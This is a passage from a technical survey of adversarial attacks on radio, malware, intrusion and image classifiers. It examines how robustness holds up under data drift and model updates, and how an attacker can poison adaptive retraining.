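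A variant of this attack suits an attacker who can access the classifier only once. Baronov and colleagues computed gradient-based perturbations for the training series, stored them, and trained generators to copy them without using the classifier again. On the largest data set, with 613 training series, the best copies almost matched the original attack. On the smallest, with 50, the weaker generators lost much of the original attack's effect. This suggests that an attacker who discards old recordings too quickly may get a generator that is up to date but weak.

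The best evidence that a perturbation generator can still work when its inputs change comes from images. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and used them against classifiers of ordinary photographs. One generator, trained on paintings with a photograph classifier guiding the training, changed 75.2% of the predictions of a different photograph classifier, DenseNet-121, although its training data contained no photographs.

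Replacing the guiding classifier had a larger effect. When a chest X-ray classifier guided training on the same paintings, the generator changed 29.0% of DenseNet-121's answers with a budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 17.1% for random noise. Even with a budget of 32 levels, it reached only 63.8%. These generators seem to depend more on the classifier than on their training images. If the same is true of radio, drifting signals would weaken a perturbation generator less than a thorough change to the classifier would. No radio study has tested this, and paintings and photographs may share visual features that have no equivalent in a drifting radio signal.

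### Testing a defence with an old generator

A defender who tests an updated classifier with an old generator may overestimate its robustness. In the drift example, the updated classifier rejects 98% of the signals from a generator trained at the start of the year, but only 5% of those from a current one. It rejects the old signals because they are outdated, not because it recognizes them as imitations, and it would reject the transmitter's own signals from the start of the year just as often.

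In a milder case from the spoofing simulation, with the spoofer at (0, 15), the classifier rejected 39% of the old generator's signals and 24% of the retrained generator's. A defender who tested only with the old generator would have overestimated the rejection rate against an attacker who retrains by 15 percentage points.

This problem may affect the results of Boroujeni, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust MIMO Physical Layer Authentication for Non-Stationary Channels*. They simulated a receiver that recognises a legitimate transmitter by its channel, while a GAN imitates that channel. Without updates, the receiver distinguished the real channel from the imitations with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, depending on whether something blocked the direct path and whether the receiver's model allowed for that. When the receiver updated its stored averages with each new measurement,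 the AUROC rose to nearly 1.

They describe the spoofer as adaptive and say it retrains as the channel changes, but they don't report how often it retrained or how a retrained spoofer compared with an old one. If the receiver tracked the channel more closely than the spoofer did, part of the near-perfect score could be due to an outdated attack. The published algorithm also updates the averages before it decides who sent the signal, so in a real system a spoofer's signals could shift the averages.

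Retraining the generator before a test doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a conventional GAN produced such poor signals that adding them to a small training set of ten examples per device lowered a fingerprint classifier's accuracy from 26.5% to 21.6%, while adding signals from their own GAN raised it to 91.3%. If a classifier rejects signals from a badly trained generator, that is weak evidence of robustness. A defender can first try the retrained generator on an ordinary classifier trained on the same recent signals. If the attack fails there too, the generator is too weak to test the defense.

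The old generator is still worth testing, because a retrained one isn't always stronger. The old generator did slightly better than the retrained one at (0, 20), and in the drift example it is far more dangerous to a classifier that nobody has updated.

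## Does robustness measured at training time hold for later data?

Robustness measured at training time usually holds only in part for later data. In malware detection, intrusion detection and image recognition, classifiers under attack were less accurate on later or unfamiliar data than on data like their training data. Drift alone causes some of this loss, but in several experiments the attack also became more effective. No published radio study appears to have measured how the robustness of a classifier trained to resist attacks changes over time.

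### Two headlines from one data set

Write $C$ for a classifier's clean accuracy, without an attack, and $R$ for its robust accuracy. The attack success rate that Ma and colleagues report is the total error under attack, $1-R$. The other common version is the share of correct answers that the attack flips. If every signal classified correctly under attack was also correct without it, this flip rate is

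$$F = \frac{C-R}{C} = 1-\frac{R}{C}.$$

Tracking robustness over time requires a baseline, the robust accuracy $R(t_0)$ on held-out signals from the training period $t_0$. The drop at a later time $t$ is $R(t_0)-R(t)$.

Here is an invented example in which drift lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 60% and robust accuracy from 30% to 25%:

| Signals out of 100 | Training period | Later |
|---|---|---|
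| Correct even under attack | 30 | 25 |
| Correct only without the attack | 65 | 35 |
| Wrong even without the attack | 5 | 40 |

The total error under attack rises from 70% to 75%, but the flip rate falls from 65 of 95 correctly classified signals (68%) to 35 of 60 (58%). A researcher could therefore correctly report that the classifier has become more vulnerable or that it has become harder to attack, depending on the measure. The two measures move in opposite directions because drift alone now causes errors on many of the signals that the attack used to flip.

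The same loss of clean accuracy can also accompany very different losses in robust accuracy. If drift makes a random 37% of signals unrecognisable, perhaps because some transmitters restarted, and leaves the rest unchanged, clean accuracy again falls to 60%. Robust accuracy falls in proportion, to 19%, and the flip rate stays at 68%. If drift instead moves every signal the same distance towards the decision boundary, so that clean accuracy also falls to 60%, robust accuracy falls to about 3% and the flip rate rises to 95%. These last two figures come from the linear model used earlier for frozen attacks, with normally distributed distances to the boundary. An operator who knows only that clean accuracy has fallen to 60% therefore can't tell how well the classifier still resists attacks.

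A drop can also look small because the baseline was poor. On Guo and colleagues' Iridium recordings, the classifier without preprocessing lost fewer percentage points of clean accuracy after the training week than the one with preprocessing, mainly because it was much less accurate to begin with.

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) also measures the share of a classifier's answers, right or wrong, that stay the same under an attack designed to change them. This measure doesn't require correct labels, so an operator could compute it on new, unlabelled signals. It can't replace robust accuracy, though, because a classifier that gives every signal the same label would score 100%.

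### Thirteen years of Android apps

The longest test of robustness over time comes from malware detection. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) covers Android apps from 2008 to 2020, sorted by the year of their last update. About 64,000 records come from emulators (software that imitates a phone) and about 78,000 from real devices. Each record has 166 static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and 288 dynamic features, which count the system calls the app makes while running.

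The researchers tested seven kinds of classifier: random forests, gradient boosting, nearest neighbours and four neural networks. They used three protocols. In the same-year protocol, they trained and tested each classifier on different apps from the same year to get a baseline. In the cross-year protocol, they trained it on one year and tested it on later years without updating it. In the expanding-window protocol, they trained it on all the years up to a given point and tested it on later ones.

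The attacks used a logistic regression surrogate, trained on the same data as the target, to compute a perturbation for each test app with the fast gradient sign method. The surrogate was therefore as old as the target, but the perturbation was new for every app, so this attack falls between a frozen and a refreshed one.

Without updates, robust accuracy dropped further as the gap between training and test years grew. The first column of the table gives the rank correlation between the gap and the drop (1 means every longer gap brought a larger drop). The last column gives the median ratio of the flip rate to that of the same-year test.

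| Data | Correlation of gap and drop | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Flip rate (%) | Flip rate relative to same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | 0.76 | 80.7 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 1.02 |
| Real device, static | 0.69 | 86.1 | 59.6 | 18.2 | 1.00 |
| Emulator, dynamic | 0.68 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Real device, dynamic | 0.56 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

These figures summarise many classifiers and years, so they don't combine exactly. In any single test, a clean accuracy of 80.7% and a flip rate of 22.2% would leave a robust accuracy of at least 62.8%.

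With dynamic features, the attack flipped almost no predictions, but robust accuracy still dropped by 17 to 18 percentage points on average. Nearly all of that drop must therefore come from ordinary errors on newer apps. With static features, where the attack did work, robust accuracy dropped by about 10 points on average.

The static features provide better evidence about the attack. In several configurations, mostly those with early training years, robust accuracy fell more steeply than clean accuracy and the flip rate rose. In the typical configuration, though, the attack flipped about the same share of correct answers as it had in the training year (the median ratio was about 1). The study shows that robust accuracy falls with time, but its evidence that old classifiers also become easier to attack is weaker and limited to some of them.

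The reported p-values for the correlations (0.003 to 0.046) match calculations on 13 points, one for each gap of zero to twelve years between training and test data. Long gaps are possible only for early training years, and only classifiers trained on 2008 data have a twelve-year gap. The effect of a classifier's age is therefore hard to separate from the effect of training on Android's first apps.

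The attacks were also weak. A linear surrogate may be a poor guide to a random forest or a recurrent network, and the researchers don't assume that it resembles the targets. Rules that kept feature values valid weakened the perturbations further, because a permission is either present or absent and system calls come in whole numbers. The fast gradient sign method could edit nine static features, but on average only four or five edits remained after the rules were applied. A second attack, SPSA, estimates the gradient from random trial changes. The rules removed all of its edits to static features and 43% to 97% of its edits to dynamic ones. Its flip rate was zero, which the researchers rightly don't count as robustness. They also didn't build working apps from the perturbed features, and none of the classifiers had been trained on attacked examples.

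In real data, retraining on static features with an expanding window raised robust accuracy but also raised the flip rate. On the emulator records, robust accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.3% and the flip rate from 22.2% to 25.6%. The real-device records show the same pattern.

We can infer little about radio from the study's numbers. Malware authors change their apps partly to escape detection, whereas an oscillator ages regardless of the classifier. Radio perturbations also don't have to be rounded to "present" or "absent", so a radio attack would keep more of its strength. The study's proposed explanation does apply to radio, though. Drift may move inputs closer to the decision boundary even while the classifier still gets them right. Robust accuracy would then fall while clean accuracy stayed high.

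### Later traffic from the same week

Intrusion detection offers a more controlled comparison over a much shorter time. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained detectors to tell attacks from harmless traffic in five days of network records. Zaro split the records at random in most experiments, but in a further test trained three detectors on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and tested them on the latest 30%.

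The perturbations changed only features that an attacker controls, such as the size and timing of the packets they send, and changed a typical feature by at most about a factor of two. The strongest attack queried the detector directly, so the attack was always up to date. The table gives percentages first for the random split, then for the time-ordered split.

| Detector | Attacks detected, unperturbed | Attacks detected, perturbed | False alarms |
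|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 → 99.5 | 99.8 → 98.5 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 100.0 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 98.2 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 → 96.2 | 90.9 → 80.3 | 1.0 → 1.6 |

The convolutional network's detection rate fell by 3.7 percentage points on unperturbed attacks and by 10.6 points on perturbed ones. Its flip rate therefore rose from about 9% to 17%. The tree-based detectors barely changed. Zaro suggests, without having checked, that they rely on features the attacker can't alter, such as the victim's replies.

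The table probably understates the loss in detection, because the two splits compare detectors at different false-alarm rates. Zaro set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on the earlier traffic, but the same threshold gave about 1.5% on the later traffic. Raising it to get back to 1% would also have lowered detection. Error rates can shift less over a short gap. Guo and colleagues set their threshold to accept 95% of genuine satellite signals from the first four days, and it accepted 94.5% on the fifth day.

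Part of the loss in Zaro's comparison comes from removing the unfair advantage of a random split, not from drift. A random split puts records from the same attack session, with almost identical statistics, in both the training and test sets. Radio recordings split at random have the same flaw, so this result applies to radio more readily than the Android one does. It suggests that a random split can inflate robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. However, the evidence comes from one neural network that had no adversarial training.

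Later data can also contain kinds of input that didn't exist at training time. In a separate test, Zaro left out one family of attacks at a time during training. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of the missing family, XGBoost 40.2% and the convolutional network 25.8%, although all three had detected more than 90% of perturbed attacks from families included in training. In radio, the counterpart would be a new modulation scheme or an unfamiliar type of device, and good robustness to small perturbations of known signals is no evidence that a classifier will detect either.

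### The disagreement in image recognition

Two older image studies seem to contradict each other. In 2019, Ding, Lui and colleagues found that adversarial robustness was highly sensitive to harmless changes in the data. In 2022, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* that robustness carries over to unseen kinds of images.

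Ding, Lui and colleagues start with theory. If one can undo a transformation of the data, it doesn't change the lowest error any classifier could reach without an attack, since a classifier could undo the transformation first. But it can change that classifier's error under attack. Take signals of 256 values, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an attacker who can change each value by 0.1. If the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5, the attack succeeds only on signals whose first value lies within 0.1 of that threshold, which is 20% of them. If the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds 128, the attacker can move the sum by 25.6, and hardly any signal is that far from the threshold. With $d$ values and budget $\epsilon$, the error under attack is at least

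$$1-\frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2},$$

or 90% here. Both tasks allow a classifier that makes no errors without an attack.

Their experiments show the same effect on photographs of ten kinds of object. They pushed the pixel values towards the extremes, which leaves the objects easy to recognise, and trained a new network adversarially on the changed images. At one setting, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Making the images brighter or darker also changed robust accuracy considerably, although networks with ordinary training performed about equally well on every version.

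Alhamoud and colleagues trained networks partly on attacked images from several sources, then tested them without updates on a held-out source. The next table gives percentages for the training sources and then for the held-out source. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and the flip rates are calculated from the other two columns.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Flip rate |
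|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.8 → 75.3 | 76.0 → 56.7 | 18 → 25 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 72.0 → 52.2 | 52.3 → 34.0 | 27 → 35 |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 79.7 → 69.2 | 58.8 → 47.1 | 26 → 32 |
| TerraIncognita (wild animals at different camera sites) | 71.6 → 27.5 | 52.9 → 4.0 | 26 → 86 |
| CAMELYON17 (tissue images from different hospitals) | 95.3 → 91.4 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 13 → 33 |

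On the new sources, these networks were still much more robust than networks with ordinary training, whose robust accuracy was below 1%. But every flip rate rose, so robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion than clean accuracy. At the unseen hospital, clean accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points while robust accuracy fell by 22, so someone monitoring clean accuracy would have seen little cause for concern. The networks lost almost all their robustness at the new camera sites.

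The studies are compatible because they changed different things. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) retrained on the changed data, so their results concern the robustness that training can achieve under new conditions. For a radio operator, this corresponds to retraining a classifier after, say, a change in how the receiver scales its signals. Even if the new classifier is as accurate as the old one, its robustness may be different. Alhamoud and colleagues (2022) kept the network and changed only the test data, which corresponds to leaving a classifier in service while conditions change.

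*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 706 image classifiers and found an almost perfectly linear relation between robustness on familiar data and robustness on shifted data. A classifier that is more robust than another at training time therefore tends to remain so when the data shifts. Li and colleagues also used the relation to predict that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted data, and their tests confirmed this. These results support using a training-time test to choose between image classifiers, but not treating its score as an estimate of robustness on later data. The relation may differ or not exist for radio drift, so radio researchers would need to measure it before relying on it.

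A measure of how much the data have changed may not help to predict the loss. Alhamoud and colleagues compared the visual distance between image sources with the loss of certified robustness, a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. They obtained the guarantee by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most frequent labels have shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, no perturbation with an energy norm below

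$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With shares of 90% and 10%, this radius is $1.28\sigma$. With 70% and 30%, it is $0.52\sigma$.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, so it remains valid on later data. But drift can shrink the radius by making the votes less clear, and the winning label may be wrong. On PACS, the average radius for pixel perturbations was only about 6% smaller on unseen sources, while the reduction at the unseen hospital was about four times as large. Robustness to changes of scale and position carried over best to photographs, even though they were visually the furthest from the other PACS sources.

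### Radio classifiers trained to resist attacks

Radio studies of defended classifiers usually test them under conditions like those in training. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* splits each data set 7:2:1 into training, validation and test parts and does not test on later dates. After adversarial training, average robust accuracy against perturbations at a tenth of the signal's power was 36.3% and 9.0% on the two data sets for recognising activities, and 99.9% and 98.5% on the two for identifying people.

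Those last two figures are higher than the same classifiers' clean accuracies, 95.8% and 97.6%, but an attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate. This is probably because the attacks on identification counted as successful only if they produced a particular wrong identity, so the classifiers' other mistakes didn't lower the figures. By this measure, a defended classifier could lose much of its clean accuracy to drift and still appear almost perfectly robust.

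Yuan and Sahay come closest to a test on later data. They tested several Wi-Fi fingerprint classifiers on a fifth day of recordings. The ones trained on attacked signals began to lose accuracy when the perturbation exceeded −27 dB relative to the signal, while Yuan and Sahay's own classifier, which uses spectrograms, was unaffected over nearly the whole range. Without a matching test on held-out signals from the training days, one can't tell whether any of the classifiers were less robust on the new day. One classifier trained on single-step attacks even became more accurate as the same kind of attack grew stronger, which usually means that the attack has stopped working properly rather than that the classifier resists it.

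Other radio studies either test on later days or test a defence, but not both. Guo and colleagues tested an unchanged classifier on 25 later days but used no crafted perturbations. Ma and colleagues tested perturbations on later days, but only against undefended classifiers. *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* reports accuracy on later days, but its "adversarial training" is meant to make the features independent of the receiver, not to defend against attacks.

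Adversarial training could make a classifier more sensitive to drift. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) compares 20 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The adversarially trained classifiers lost a larger share of their accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, but not on new images that preserved the coincidental links between objects and backgrounds in the training data. The researchers conclude that adversarial training made the classifiers rely more on those links.

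RF fingerprinting may be especially prone to this, since fingerprint classifiers already tend to learn features of the room instead of the device. A small perturbation can hide or imitate a hardware distortion more easily than a room's echoes, so adversarial training, which favours features that small perturbations can't change, could strengthen that tendency. No radio experiment has tested this. Modulation classifiers should be less exposed, because the phase and amplitude differences they must recognise are usually much larger than a hardware fingerprint.

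## Can a classifier be kept up to date without losing its robustness?

A malware classifier can be kept up to date without losing its robustness, at least against an attacker who doesn't adapt, if each update includes newly attacked examples as well as new clean ones. No published radio study appears to show the same. In the closest one, a new training method and a later adaptation step cut a modulation classifier's error rate under attack on a new data set from 80% to 39%, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from resisting the attack. Updating also creates a new weakness, because an attacker can manipulate the incoming signals that a receiver learns from.

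### Why a clean update can undo adversarial training

Adversarial training often makes a classifier ignore features that help it classify clean signals but are easy to falsify. Updating the classifier on clean signals makes it use those features again.

Suppose a fingerprint classifier tells transmitter A from transmitter B by two measurements of each signal. The first averages +1 for A and −1 for B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so it separates the transmitters better. An attacker can shift each measurement by $\epsilon = 0.2$, which hardly affects the first but usually reverses the sign of the second. The classifier adds the first measurement to $w$ times the second and answers "A" when the sum is positive. With independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy under attack is

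$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+0.1w-\epsilon(1+w)}{\sqrt{1+0.0025\,w^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives the clean accuracy.

| Weight $w$ on the second measurement | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 79 |
| 5 | 93 | 61 |
| 10 | 96 | 43 |
| 40 | 99 | 8 |

Adversarial training gives $w=0$, because each unit of weight adds 0.1 to the average score but lets the attacker subtract 0.2. Clean training gives $w=40$. Fine-tuning the robust classifier on clean signals therefore moves $w$ from 0 toward 40, down the table. Clean accuracy improves at every step, so the usual monitoring would give the operator no reason to stop.

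The signals in this example have not drifted. When signals do drift, they may also end up too close to the decision boundary, because adversarial training kept it at a distance only from the old signals. Restoring that distance requires recent signals, their labels, and attacks computed against the current classifier. Labels are usually the scarcest.

### A modulation classifier that meets an attack and new data together

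Owfi and colleagues first trained a modulation classifier to adapt quickly to unfamiliar attacks, then adapted it to a new data set using only 5 or 10 labelled signals per modulation type. The first stage follows a method that Bamdad, Owfi and Afghah (2025) developed for a single data set without drift (*Adaptive Meta-learning-based Adversarial Training for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*).

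To begin the first stage, the researchers trained eleven surrogate networks, each with a different architecture, on RML2016.10a. They attacked each network with five methods, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the universal perturbation of Sadeghi and Larsson. This gave 55 pairs of attack and surrogate, each with its own set of attacked signals. They used 50 pairs for training and kept five for the final test.

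They then applied meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. Each of the 50 pairs is one task, and its signals form two groups, a support set and a query set. Training first takes a trial step on the support set,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{support}}(\theta),$$

and then changes the original parameters so that the trial step would have worked better on the query set:

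$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{query}}(\theta').$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Ordinary adversarial training optimizes the parameters so that they already resist the attacks in the training data, while meta-learning optimizes them to resist an attack after a small correction, which should also help with attacks that weren't in the training data.

The second stage takes place after deployment, on signals from RML2018.01a. This data set simulates more difficult channels, and its signals are eight times as long. The researchers kept the seven modulation types that both data sets contain. The receiver has many unlabelled new signals and a few labelled ones, which come from pilots (known signals that a transmitter sends so that receivers can calibrate themselves). It adapts by solving

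$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_d}\;\big[L_{\text{old}}+L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{domain}}\big].$$

The first two terms are the classification losses on labelled old and new signals. The third is the loss of the domain-adaptation discriminator, with parameters $\theta_d$, which predicts which data set a signal came from. The layers that extract features, with parameters $\theta_f$, are trained to increase this loss. If this works, the final layer, with parameters $\theta_y$, receives similar features for old and new signals, so what it learned from the plentiful old labels also applies to the new signals.

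The table gives the error rates on attacked signals from the new data set. "Fine-tuning" uses only the labelled new signals, and "domain adaptation" is the procedure above.

| Training before deployment | No adaptation | Fine-tuning, 5 per class | Fine-tuning, 10 per class | Domain adaptation, 5 per class | Domain adaptation, 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.857 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.812 | 0.771 |
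| Clean signals | 0.796 | 0.691 | 0.638 | 0.624 | 0.561 |
| Adversarial training | 0.660 | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.558 | 0.520 |
| Meta-learning | 0.536 | 0.505 | 0.452 | 0.465 | 0.391 |

Guessing among seven types gives an error rate of 6/7, or 0.857, which is the same as the untrained network's rate. Before adaptation, the network trained on clean signals did little better. The best combination still mislabelled nearly four signals in ten.

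The advantage of meta-learning over clean training shrank from 0.26 to 0.17 during adaptation with ten labelled signals per class. Those signals already contained the attacker's perturbations, so the adaptation was also a brief round of adversarial training. The remaining advantage is therefore not good evidence that robustness survives an update on clean signals. To test for the conflict in the two-measurement example, the researchers would have had to adapt the classifier on clean signals and then attack it.

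The study does not report enough results to separate the effects of drift and attack. Separating them would require the error rates on attacked signals from the old data set and on unattacked signals from both data sets. Without these, the fall from 0.796 to 0.536 could mean that the meta-learned classifier resists attacks, that training on 50 kinds of distortion prepared it for unfamiliar channels, or both. Some of the remaining errors may come from ordinary noise, since the data include signals much weaker than the noise.

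The experiment also replaces one simulated data set with another all at once, whereas a deployed receiver might meet a slow drift, a restart or a daily cycle. The attack was up to date, because the researchers retrained the attacker's surrogates on the new data set. But it was less novel than the word "unseen" suggests. Each attack method appears in eleven of the 55 pairs, so withholding five pairs can't have removed any method from the training.

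The strongest practical result is that meta-learning reduces the number of labels needed to adapt. To reach roughly the same accuracy, the meta-learned classifier with domain adaptation needed 5 labelled signals per class (35 in total), the adversarially trained one 15 per class, and the one trained on clean signals 26, or 57 with fine-tuning alone. The meta-learned classifier also adapted in 0.46 seconds, compared with 1.7 to 3.4 seconds for the others, though it took longer to train beforehand (610 seconds instead of 382 to 420). But a station that monitors other people's transmissions often doesn't know their pilots, so an analyst would have to label even those 35 signals.

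### What retraining restores in malware detection

Malware researchers have tested updates on data from successive years. The Android study from the previous section, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, shows the effect of clean retraining alone, since none of its classifiers had adversarial training. The table gives the average drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points, from the training year to later years.

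| Training data | Emulator, static | Real device, static | Emulator, dynamic | Real device, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, never updated | 10.5 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
| All years so far | 3.6 | 1.4 | 22.7 | 18.7 |
| Smaller sample from all years so far | 6.8 | 3.6 | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| Latest three years | 10.5 | 6.8 | 20.2 | 17.5 |

For static features, such as permissions, retraining on the whole history recovered most of the loss. A much smaller sample drawn from all years also helped, so part of the benefit came from the variety of the data rather than its quantity. Training on only the latest three years helped less. For dynamic features, which count system calls, every kind of retraining made the loss larger. Retraining also lowered clean accuracy, which fell from 74% to 61% on the emulator records with the full history, so the old records seem to have misled the classifiers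 about the new ones.

None of this retraining made the attack less effective. The flip rate on static features rose after retraining on the full history, and it also rose after the other two kinds of retraining, to between 19% and 30%.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared clean updates with updates that include attacked examples, using Android apps from 2021 to 2024 and seven types of detector. The attacker is a reinforcement-learning agent that learns which pieces of code from harmless apps to add to malware so that a detector classifies it as harmless. The table shows averages over three years. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. Attack success counts only malware that the detectors catch in its original form.

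| Maintenance | F1 score | Attack success, attacker trained with full access (%) | Attack success, attacker trained on a surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning every month | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Active learning with attacked examples | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

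Active learning selects which new examples to label, in this case the 400 apps each month whose classification was least certain. It nearly doubled the F1 score but left the attack almost as effective as before. Adversarial training did the reverse. When the researchers hardened the detectors first and then updated them on unattacked apps, attack success climbed back to about 20%, as expected from the two-measurement example. The last row shows the researchers' own method. Every month, they train a new attacker against the current detector on that month's malware and add the disguised malware it produces to the update. This kept nearly all of both the accuracy and the robustness.

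The attackers in this comparison learned their methods during the detector's original training period and never changed them. Against detectors given adversarial training at the start, new attackers trained on those hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the old attackers, although the two tests cover different periods. McFadden and colleagues don't report testing a new attacker against the combined method, so its 0.6% attack success rate is probably too optimistic.

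New techniques help the attacker even more. In another experiment, the researchers hardened the detectors using only half of the available code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while one with the full set succeeded 91.3% of the time. The radio equivalent might be an attacker who buys a stronger amplifier or learns to make perturbations that tolerate time shifts.

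The study also offers evidence on whether retraining defeats an old attack. When the attacker's surrogate was trained on data from a different year than the target's, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, the same as when the years matched. However, the attacker could query the target up to twenty times per app, which a radio attacker normally can't do. A closer comparison to a radio attack is malware disguised using the surrogate and submitted to the target only once, which succeeded 59.4% of the time whether or not the years matched.

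### Robustness to one attack and not another

An updated classifier can resist the attack used in its training but still be vulnerable to a different one. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) studied a Windows malware detector that uses the same kind of domain adaptation as Owfi and colleagues' classifier. The detector converts each program into an image to classify it. Every month from July to November 2024, they updated it with data from the spring and 500 labelled programs from the current month, then tested it on the following month.

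They used two attacks. One makes small changes to the image's pixels and requires full knowledge of the detector. The other rewrites the program's function calls without changing what the program does, and requires only the detector's scores. The table gives averages over the five months.

| Attacked examples in the update | Pixel attack succeeds (%) | Rewriting attack succeeds (%) | Unmodified malware detected (%) | Hours per update |
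|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| Pixel attack, new data only | 28.6 | 15.0 | 68.4 | 0.71 |
| Pixel attack, old and new data | 3.2 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| Rewriting attack, new data only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| Rewriting attack, old and new data | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

Training against pixel changes gave no reliable protection against rewriting, and training against rewriting gave none against pixel changes. Protection also didn't extend far beyond the attack strength used in training. When the pixel changes were four times as large, the attack succeeded against the third detector in the table 75.9% of the time. Training with the larger changes reduced this to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unmodified malware.

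Robustness learned from old data carried over to new data when the attack changed pixels. Attacking the old data as well as the new cut the attack's success rate from 28.6% to 3.2%. When the attack rewrote programs, attacking the old data helped little, and detection fell to 31.3%. Li and colleagues explain that each rewriting is specific to one program, so the detector learns little from it about others. Their method also replaced the old malware with its rewritten versions instead of keeping both, which may account for much of the drop in detection.

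These success rates come from small samples. To compare all versions of the detector fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that every version caught. In one month, this left 54 programs at the strictest threshold.

One paper proposes, but doesn't build, a pair of malware detectors, each trained against a different attack, that raise an alarm if either recognises malware. An attacker would have to fool both at once. The operator would have to train and run two models and accept more false alarms, up to 2% if each model has a rate of 1%. The either-detector rule doesn't apply to a signal classifier with many labels, so the operator would need another rule for cases where the two models disagree.

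### When the attacker aims at the update

Labels are so scarce in radio that some researchers do without them. In test-time adaptation, a deployed classifier adjusts itself to each batch of unlabelled signals before it labels them. One common way is to renew the normalisation inside the network. If $z_i$ is an internal value that the network computes for signal $i$, normalisation replaces it with

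$$\hat z_i = \frac{z_i-\mu_B}{\sigma_B},$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation over the current batch. If a new channel makes all signals weaker, this brings the values back to the range the later layers expect. Many methods also change some of the network's parameters to lower the entropy of its answers, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to label $c$. Low entropy means confident answers, whether or not they are right.

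The label of one signal then depends on the others in its batch. If an attacker raises $z$ by 5 on a fifth of the signals, $\mu_B$ rises by 1, and the normalised values of all the untouched signals shift. A classifier that doesn't adapt lacks this weakness because it treats each signal separately.

In *ADA*, Rifat, De Lucia and colleagues tested an attack on modulation classifiers that adapt to new data. They trained two networks on 24 modulation types at one noise level, then let them adapt to other levels in batches of 64 signals. The attack perturbed a fifth of each batch, and accuracy on the unperturbed signals fell with all three adaptation methods, including one that skips low-confidence signals. The attack did up to 20.3% more damage than an earlier one designed for images, although it needed no labels.

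When an attacker perturbed a tenth of each batch, the most vulnerable adaptation method left the classifier 9.23% less accurate than if it had never adapted. When the attacker perturbed 40%, the classifier did no better than guessing with any of the three methods. Adaptation was still worthwhile under a weaker attack that used less computation.

The attacker in these experiments knew the network's parameters and could read the untouched signals in the batch. Rifat and colleagues suggest that this access might require a malicious insider. They also added the perturbations digitally. An attacker working over the air would have much less knowledge and control, so the results show how badly adaptation can fail but not how often it would. The paper proposes no defence. An operator could keep the original classifier and return to it when the adapted one gives unexpected results, but without labels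 it is hard to tell which of the two is wrong.

Attackers can also target updates that use labelled data. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, simulated receivers that use a neural network to decode messages rather than classify signals. For each block of data, the receiver retrains on 200 pilot symbols and then decodes 50,000 message symbols. The attacker disturbs only the pilots, using a surrogate model trained on pilots it recorded earlier.

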